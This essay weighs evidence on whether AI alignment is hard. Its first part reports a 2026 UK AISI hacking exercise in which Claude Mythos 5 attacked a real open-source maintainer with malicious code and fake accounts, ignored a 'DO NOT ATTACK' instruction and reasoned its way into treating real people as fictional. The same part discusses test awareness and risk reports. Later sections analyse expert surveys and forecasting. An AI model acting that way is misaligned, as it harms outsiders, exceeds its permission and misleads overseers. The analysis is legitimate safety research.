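Researchers learn about the alignment of existing models from staged tests and unplanned incidents, and a case from July 2026 was both. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was running a hacking exercise in which AI models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Staff had switched off some safety filters and left the models connected to the real internet. On 28 July they noticed unusual data leaving their systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models had acted without permission against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

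In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no harm.

### What Mythos 5 knew

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The incident is mainly evidence of poor judgment if this was an honest mistake, but it is evidence about alignment if the model had good reason to think the people were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that AISI did not know at first how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

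To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the model submitted the code. Models on long tasks routinely work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into that summary, implying or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model carry on, with another program imitating the internet so that its actions had no real effects. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the rules of the exercise allowed the attack.

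With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack was harmful and against the rules. But it still attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, and identified 15 kinds of bad reason in its answers. In about nine in ten answers, it cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In some, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. All of these reasons supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and think the most likely motive was finishing the task. Anthropic called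 the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

This weakens one of the reassuring arguments from theory. Thorstad took GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours as a sign that models trained on human writing understand what people mean. Mythos 5 also gave the right answer when asked, but then did the opposite during a long task. What a model says it should do is therefore weak evidence of what it will do. The size of the gap between answers and actions depended on the question, however. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked after answering yes. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap.

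### Attack rates across models

Järviniemi and colleagues then checked how unusual the incident was. They generated 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model had the chance to attack an outsider it had no permission to target, and tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

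| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or against the rules |
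| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 scored zero mostly because it could not find a way to attack, and in the replays of the real incident it often carried on attacking. So did Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which scored 1% and 0.3% on this test. The results differ partly because the replays counted preparing an attack as attacking and started with an attack already under way. A model's rate of misconduct therefore depends on how one describes the case.

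A pessimist would say that the model could tell right from wrong when asked, but its training did not make it act accordingly. An optimist would point out that AISI had told the model to hack, that hacking exercises often include staged characters, and that the model was trying to finish the job AISI had set it. Nothing suggests that the model had long-term goals of its own, which is what Hubinger fears most from training on long tasks.

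The likelihood ratio depends on how often one would expect such an incident if alignment were easy. Someone might put the chance of one happening by now at 80% if alignment is hard and 40% if alignment is easy but developers are careless, which gives a ratio of 2. A pessimist might lower the second figure to 20%, because a model ignoring "DO NOT ATTACK" looks like more than carelessness, and get a ratio of 4. An optimist who expects misconduct in hacking exercises either way would get a ratio not much above 1.

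### Evidence that alignment is easier

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released after Mythos 5, had rates of 1% or less in the same table. When these models held back, they mostly wrote that attacking would be harmful or against the rules. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays.

Before the incident, some of the same AISI researchers had tested for a danger closer to the one that worries theorists, that AI systems will undermine safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used four frontier models as coding assistants in a setting modelled on an AI lab and found no confirmed case of sabotage. Two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in safety research, which is a nuisance for researchers but, unlike sabotage, is done openly.

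Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million of its transcripts, mostly records of tests and training, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

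That is one incident for every 120 million transcripts, compared with 9 in 43 for Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise. The rates differ mostly because few of the 481 million transcripts can have given a model a chance to attack a real outsider. The search could also have missed incidents, since it relied on Claude to read the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four. It is good evidence that Anthropic did not have a large number of unnoticed break-ins, but it provides little evidence of how models behave when they get the chance.

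The table illustrates how much the remaining results should change the minds of three readers who all start with a 50% credence that alignment is hard. Its likelihood ratios are invented, and it treats the results as independent.

| Result | Pessimist | Undecided reader | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 attacked a real person | 4 for hard | 2 for hard | 1.2 for hard |
| Newer Anthropic models attacked far less | 1 (no effect) | 1.3 for easy | 3 for easy |
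| No confirmed sabotage of safety research | 1 (no effect) | 1.2 for easy | 2 for easy |
| Credence that alignment is hard | 80% | 56% | 17% |

None of these ratios is absurd. The pessimist thinks a model would also look better if it had learned to recognise tests, or to wait before misbehaving. The optimist thinks quick improvement after a failure is what we would see if alignment were tractable. Which reader is closest to the truth depends largely on how strongly good behaviour in a test indicates that a model is aligned.

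### Tests that models recognise

A model that behaves well only because it has noticed a test may behave differently elsewhere. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models' good results come from better training or from awareness of testing. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 considered whether it was in a test of alignment in only 2% of the simulated exercises, much less often than the newer Anthropic models did. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly a test of alignment 45% of the time.

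Suppose Mythos 5.1 were as badly aligned as Mythos 5, attacking in 60% of the exercises it took to be genuine and in none that it recognised as tests. Its overall attack rate would then be 0.3% only if it recognised 99.5% of all the exercises as tests. If it were half as prone to attack, it would still have had to recognise 99%. So unless it recognised almost all of them, training must have improved something.

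This reassurance has two weaknesses. A model might behave well whenever it slightly suspects it is being tested, which could happen on every run more easily than outright recognition, and it might not write that suspicion down. The rates are also imprecise. Opus 5.5's rate of zero comes from 300 runs, three for each exercise. Even if all 300 were independent, a model with a true attack rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of producing no attacks. A 1% rate would be high for a model that does long tasks for millions of people.

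Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that thinks its target is fake may attack more readily than it would attack a real one. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of its runs. Its 32% figure may therefore overstate the danger, though the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. But Mythos 5 also thought its target was fake when it was real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, which was real work. They advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model wrote that nothing was real.

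Test awareness therefore weakens good results more than bad ones. An optimist could fairly object that bad behaviour then always counts as evidence, while good behaviour can always be dismissed as a performance. Researchers can address this by measuring how much awareness matters. They can make tests more realistic and see whether the rate of misconduct changes, or compare runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it did not. If the two rates are close, good results regain most of their value. AISI is working on more realistic simulations, and it left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replays because the model suspected a simulation too often.

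### Repairs that may miss the cause

When developers find a fault in a model, they usually train the next one to avoid it. This may remove the cause, or only the behaviour that exposed it. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the cause here is training that rewards finishing tasks, which may have favoured models that believe whatever lets them carry on. If so, a developer could train a model never to attack an outsider in a hacking exercise without removing its tendency to believe what is convenient. That tendency might then show up in accounting or safety research.

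AISI found some signs of a shared cause. Compared with Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 less often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was fake, but the same kinds of reasons tended to be common in all three models. This is consistent with training having weakened a habit without removing it. The evidence is indirect, since AISI lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trains its models, and all the tests were hacking exercises.

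Repeating the old test can hardly show whether a repair reached the cause of a problem or only removed the symptom. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing in the first case and 90% in the second. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of less than 1.1. On a new kind of test, which nobody had in mind when making the repair, the chances might be 90% and 30%, giving a ratio of 3. The blogger thezvi makes a similar point about lists of dangers in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If developers list eight ways an AI could cause a catastrophe and deal with all eight, this is reassuring about other dangers only if they did not design their safeguards around the list.

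### Models too weak for the test that matters

In Järviniemi and colleagues' exercises, the rate of attack rose with capability up to a point. Among Anthropic's models it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, and among OpenAI's from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. They think this may be partly because the weaker models lacked the means to attack. A model that stops only when it gets stuck will do more harm as it becomes more skilled, even if its goals never change. The rise for the Anthropic models may be smaller than it looks, because Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might otherwise have attacked more.

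No current model could succeed at a takeover, so tests can't directly show how a model would behave if it could. UK AISI acknowledged a milder form of this problem after finding no sabotage in tests of Claude models. It noted that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when it was confident of success, and that AISI's method might not catch a model that was waiting.

This limit is central to the most detailed official judgment of the danger from current models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic has kept for internal use. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from their misalignment to be low as of 15 July, about two weeks before AISI discovered the incident. When Anthropic published the report in August, it had not yet reviewed AISI's transcripts.

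The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes how Anthropic divides the misalignment that might arise on its own into known faults, unknown faults that would appear in many situations, and unknown faults that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is the probability that the fault exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic rates these factors in words instead of numbers. For example, it rates known faults as certain to be present but expects little harm from them, and it thinks unknown faults that would appear in many situations are very unlikely.

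Most of these levels depend on the claim that the models probably can't undermine oversight in secret. If that is true, the absence of observed plotting is good evidence that there is none, but if it is false, much of the rest of the argument fails. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble, because it had collected about 141,000 transcripts of exercises with unintended internet access before events at OpenAI prompted a review. The review found that models had hacked real websites in three incidents. That is a fair point about Anthropic's attention, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model could hide from people who were looking, because Anthropic had not been searching those transcripts for break-ins.

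METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

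METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the power to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

### What a number would have added

Both documents describe the risk in words, not numbers, as Anthropic's earlier reports did. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In 2026 Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, very low but higher than for previous models, and in August it raised the rating to "low". Readers can tell that the risk went up, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold.

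With a number, readers could also have seen how much of the "low" rating was caution. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's claims add up to a very low risk, and the company rated it low to allow for uncertainty about the argument. That allowance is the "otherwise" term that Ord and colleagues wanted safety reports to include, but nobody can check its size without figures. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if models cannot undermine oversight in secret and 2% if they can. If "unlikely" means a 5% chance that they can, the total risk is about 0.11%. If it means 20%, the total is about 0.41%. In both cases, nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the central claim is wrong, which is the part METR was least sure Anthropic could check.

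Describing risk in words can also make two parties seem to agree more than they do. METR and Anthropic both said "low", but one could have meant 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI automating AI research. METR had much fuller access for this review, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The threshold wasn't a probability, but it was definite enough for METR to disagree with Anthropic about whether the models had crossed it.

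Anthropic has no record of past catastrophes from which to derive a precise figure, and people might quote 0.1% as if someone had measured it. Even so, separate rough figures for alignment and capability would have been more useful here than one overall figure, because METR based its agreement mostly on capability. Suppose Anthropic and METR both put the risk at 0.1%. That could be a 50% chance that a model has dangerous goals times a 0.2% chance that it could act on them successfully, or a 1% chance of dangerous goals times a 10% chance of success. If a later model has a 50% chance of success and alignment is no better, the risk becomes 25% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. Both original estimates would count as "low", though alignment is very hard in the first case and nearly solved in the second.

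## Surveys, and whose judgment counts as expert

When tests can't settle a question, people often ask experts. For the difficulty of alignment, the answer depends heavily on which experts reply and how the question is worded.

### What AI researchers answer

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people replied. Each person received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents also estimated the probability that AI that outperforms people at every task would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" in the long run.

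| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI that outperforms people at every task turns out "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The researchers' estimate is 5%, 10%, 14% or 19%, depending on the wording of the question and whether one reports the median or the mean. On the first wording, answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

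Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second row should not be higher than the first, but it is, as it was in the 2022 round of the survey. Each person saw only one wording, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the organisers assigned the wordings at random, and the gap between the means is so large that it is unlikely to be an accident. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to picture. Answers about dates depended even more on the wording. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not give them a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116, although occupations consist of tasks.

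None of these figures is a probability that alignment fails, because AI could also cause a catastrophe through misuse or war. One question about alignment itself summarised Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and 57% of respondents thought this problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI. That comparison doesn't give a probability, and it concerns literal obedience, which no longer looks like the main danger. Another question listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043. Respondents thought "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only trait with a median probability below 50%.

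In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, people who saw examples of rare events gave far lower probabilities of extinction, so the researchers' 5% might mean "very unlikely". Katja Grace, who leads the survey of researchers, disputes this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, probably not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be attempts to write a tiny number. This is a good reply to the claim that people entered the wrong number, but it doesn't show that they had a reason for choosing 5% over 1%.

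AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a newer round, from 2024. Its full title describes the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### The people who did not reply

Only 15% of the people contacted for Grace and colleagues' *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) took part. If half of them gave a probability of 5% or higher, the share of the whole profession that would do so could be anywhere from under 8% to over 92%, depending on what the 85% who didn't respond think. A commenter on the paper suspected that many unconcerned researchers had never opened the survey.

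The organisers had tried to prevent this by paying each respondent $50 and describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and extinction first came up on the third page. The organisers also looked up 589 people who had not replied and compared them with 369 who had. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. In the 2024 round, twelve people explained why they had declined. Two of them did so partly to avoid effects they expected such research to have, such as more campaigning to slow AI down.

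Respondents who had thought little or hardly at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts regards this as strong evidence that the figure was not produced by worried people being more likely to respond, since people seldom spend 15 minutes on a survey because of a subject they hardly think about. It is much weaker evidence against the commenter's suspicion, because people who find the subject silly could still be missing from the sample.

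The finding also weakens the case for treating the 5% as expert judgment. Respondents who had thought least about the question could answer "I can't remember thinking about this". If these respondents gave the same median as everyone else, the 5% may be a first impression that AI researchers share, and knowing how to train a neural network may have contributed little to it.

### Worried because they looked, or looking because they were worried

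One way to get past first impressions is to ask people who work on the problem. They usually give higher estimates, and this has two very different explanations.

Imagine 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 900 put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and 100 put it at 30%. If 1% of the first group and 40% of the second go into safety work, the safety field has 9 members at 2% and 40 at 30%. Its median is 30%, while the median for the whole profession is still 2%. Someone who surveyed both could report that specialists rate the danger fifteen times higher, even though no one has learned anything about the danger. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people observed are not representative of the whole group.

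Now suppose that all 1,000 researchers start at 2%, and that 49 of them go into safety work because they enjoy the mathematics. They study the arguments and run the tests, and 40 of them end up at 30%. A survey of the safety field would get the same answers as before, but in this case the rest of the profession ought to give those answers weight.

The selection effect has to be strong to flip the median by itself. If there are nine unworried researchers for every worried one, the worried must be more than nine times as likely to join the field. Nobody has measured the real ratio, which would require a record of what people believed before they entered the field and what those who left came to believe. Departures can distort the median too. When Garriga-Alonso left his safety job, the field lost an optimist, which would tend to raise its average level of worry without making anyone more worried.

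Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to attend an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event on the subject almost the same question as the first one in the table. Before the event began, their median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for AI researchers. Much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend, although the wording differed slightly, respondents chose from bands instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. Similar caution applies when organisers choose participants for their views, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it asked worried experts to debate sceptics.

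In Grace and colleagues' survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. Grace and colleagues pointed out that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions about it, but that people may also think about it because they are concerned. The gap is also smaller than one would expect if careful study reliably led to great worry.

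### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, argued that sceptics may often be people who haven't come across the arguments. Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academic AI researchers, and found two clusters of belief. Respondents in one saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while those in the other expected advanced AI to be an agent that resists control. About three-quarters of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% said they knew Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

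Respondents who knew the safety concepts were less likely to hold the reassuring beliefs. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than people, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

This fits Field's explanation, but selection could also explain it, because worried people are more likely to read the safety literature and learn its vocabulary. The link was also fairly weak, with a correlation of −0.23 between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported Field's study, and only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied.

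Field also ran an experiment in which respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read a randomly chosen passage and rated the statements again. Some read Russell on alignment or Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, and others read a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the readings had an effect. If sceptics doubted the danger mainly because nobody had explained it to them, a good explanation should have changed more minds. But the test was weak, because the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people got that far.

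The most worried respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others did. 51% of all respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many had reached part of the theorists' conclusion without knowing the theorists' term for it.

### Asking only the specialists

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to rate only the risks they said they knew about. The researchers used the Delphi technique, which Beard and colleagues had recommended for AI. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries spread probabilities across five levels of harm for 24 AI risks.

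The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI misalignment by 2030 at about 17% if companies and governments added no new safeguards, and at 9% with pragmatic safeguards. A catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. That is far less severe than an existential catastrophe, so the 17% is not comparable to the researchers' 5%.

The pattern of disagreement is more useful than the figures. The experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power than about risks such as cybercrime, where past cases can inform the estimates. Saeri and colleagues link the greater disagreement to a lack of base rates. The experts still disagreed after reading one another's reasons for three rounds, and Saeri and colleagues conclude that the method exposes such disputes without resolving them.

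They also warn that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried, and that asking people only about their own specialities may add to this. People who have spent years studying one danger have usually chosen to do so. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so the study in effect combines 24 panels of people who each had a reason to care about their panel's subject.

### The same test for everyone

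If self-selection is a reason to discount safety researchers' estimates, it is also a reason to discount those of other groups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. The table applies the same test to other groups, including superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with a proven record in earlier short-range tournaments. Its entries are plausible suspicions, most of which nobody has measured.

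| Group | Why its members may be a skewed sample | What they may know that others don't |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Worried people are likelier to join, and funding depends on the problem being serious | The arguments and test results in detail |
| AI company staff | People who think the work reckless tend to stay away or leave | Unreleased models and how developers train them |
| Academics outside safety | Many entered AI because they were hopeful about it | How machine learning works, and how often bold claims about it have failed |
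| Superforecasters | They earned the title on short-range questions, where expecting little change often pays | How to weigh evidence without a stake in the result |
| Philosophers who write on AI risk | They chose the subject, and a striking argument earns more attention than a cautious one | Which premise an argument depends on |

Financial interests can bias experts in either direction. An employee whose savings are in company shares loses money if regulators slow down new models, and a safety researcher may lose a grant if funders decide that alignment is easy. Concern for status can also bias them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, when many people still dismissed superintelligence as science fiction and a researcher who took it seriously risked looking foolish. Since then Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel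 laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, have said publicly that AI could endanger civilisation, so a researcher who voices worry now risks much less ridicule.

In the AI Impacts surveys, the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If status strongly affected private answers, the median should have risen as worry became respectable, though anonymity may have protected the answers from that influence. The steady median is also puzzling because AI went from playing board games to holding conversations between 2016 and 2023, and one would expect that to raise or lower people's estimates of the danger.

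If a group has a selection effect, a hundred similar answers from its members should count as far fewer than a hundred pieces of evidence, and it is useful to ask which members changed their minds after joining. But the selection effect gives someone who dislikes the group's estimates little reason to adopt another group's.

### Who is left inside the companies

Selection can also happen as people leave. Suppose an AI company has 100 safety staff, of whom 45 put the risk at 5% and 55 put it at 30%. Their median is 30%. If 20 of the more worried people resign, the median falls to 5%, although nobody who stayed has become less worried.

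Several people left frontier AI companies in the autumn of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported in September that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. On 8 October, Bengio argued for leaving in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

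A day later OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job.

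Five departures are too few to change the average opinion at companies with thousands of employees, but they could still change what outsiders hear. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, a survey of the remaining staff would reflect both what they think and what they feel safe saying. If OpenAI's account is correct, staff have no reason to keep quiet about safety, but an employee who isn't sure which account to believe may do so anyway.

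Resignations also get more news coverage than decisions to stay, and outsiders can't assume that everyone who stays is reassured. Evan Hubinger still leads alignment science work at Anthropic, and the same newsletter gave his personal estimate of extinction risk as above 10% within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk. If many worried employees took Bengio's advice and left, that assumption would become more accurate, but the companies would have fewer people looking for problems, and those who left would lose access to the newest models.

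### When expert judgment deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and nurses, examined when to trust an expert's judgment. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and that the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt feedback. Fire commanders and experienced nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead usually don't, however confident they feel.

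Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and poor at others. Engineers who train AI models find out within days or weeks whether a training change improved the results. Researchers who test models for misbehaviour also learn quickly whether a repair fixed the fault they targeted. Their judgment about existing models should therefore be quite reliable. But none of them has had feedback on a system that could take over the world, and if such a system behaves differently from weaker ones, the cues they learned may mislead them.

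Forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked against results, and their record is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly right for a set of tests related to AI research. Three-quarters of these forecasters had also given more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy shows that people worried about AI can be good judges of its progress, but it doesn't test their estimates of the risk.

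The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed did much worse on one famous example. In 2023 their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came three years later, in November 2026. One miss can't show that a whole set of forecasts is bad, but people who had learned reliable cues about the pace of AI should seldom be this surprised. It is also hard to know how to correct the researchers' risk estimates for this error. Faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment, which suggests that their estimates are too low, but the same systems might help to solve it.

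Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and alignment researchers rely partly on explicit arguments that others can check. But a person still has to decide how much weight each argument deserves, and that judgment is an intuition of a kind that no one has been able to train. On present evidence, no group meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions when judging whether a system capable of taking over would be aligned.

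### Asking the machines

Language models have read more about AI risk than any person, and nearly all of them give similar estimates. When 241 models answered the first wording of the question in Grace and colleagues' survey, their median estimate of existential risk from AI was 10%. Julian Kauk, the University of Jena psychologist who ran the study, found that the surveyed researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

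The weight this agreement deserves depends on how far the models share the same errors. A standard formula treats *n* opinions as equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between any two opinions' errors. If *r* is 0.1, the 241 models are equivalent to about ten independent judges. If it is 0.5, they are equivalent to two. The higher value seems closer to the truth because the models share so much training text. In addition, 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities, so the 10% probably repeats published human estimates in part. Anyone who cites the models in support of Grace and colleagues' survey risks counting the survey twice.

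The formula also applies to people. If a hundred safety researchers learned the subject from the same few essays and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, their combined judgment provides about as much information as that of three independent judges.

Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as models repeating their training data. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. We would expect this if more capable models understood the danger better, but also if they reproduced the worried part of the literature more faithfully, or if their developers had trained them to take risks seriously. Newer models also agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, though Kauk notes that they may share more training data.

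Kauk suggests separating these explanations by training models on data without any published estimates and seeing what figure they give. If a model that had never been trained on the 5% or 10% estimates still gave a similar figure, that would be better evidence than the answers of 241 models that had. It would still have learned from human arguments about AI, and it would have had no more feedback than people get on whether its estimate was right.

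## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Nobody can get feedback on whether a system capable of taking over the world would be aligned. One way to choose between rival estimates is to score forecasters on questions about the next few years, where feedback is plentiful, and then trust the best scorers on whether such a system would be aligned.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 to find out whether this would work. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Most of the superforecasters had earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

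From June to October the participants forecast 172 questions, some of which would resolve within two years and others not until 2100. They worked partly in teams and could read one another's reasons. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

The institute published the results in 2023. The table shows each group's median probabilities for events by 2100. Here, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

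| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. As with the survey of AI researchers, none of these figures is a probability that alignment fails.

### Why so few people changed their minds

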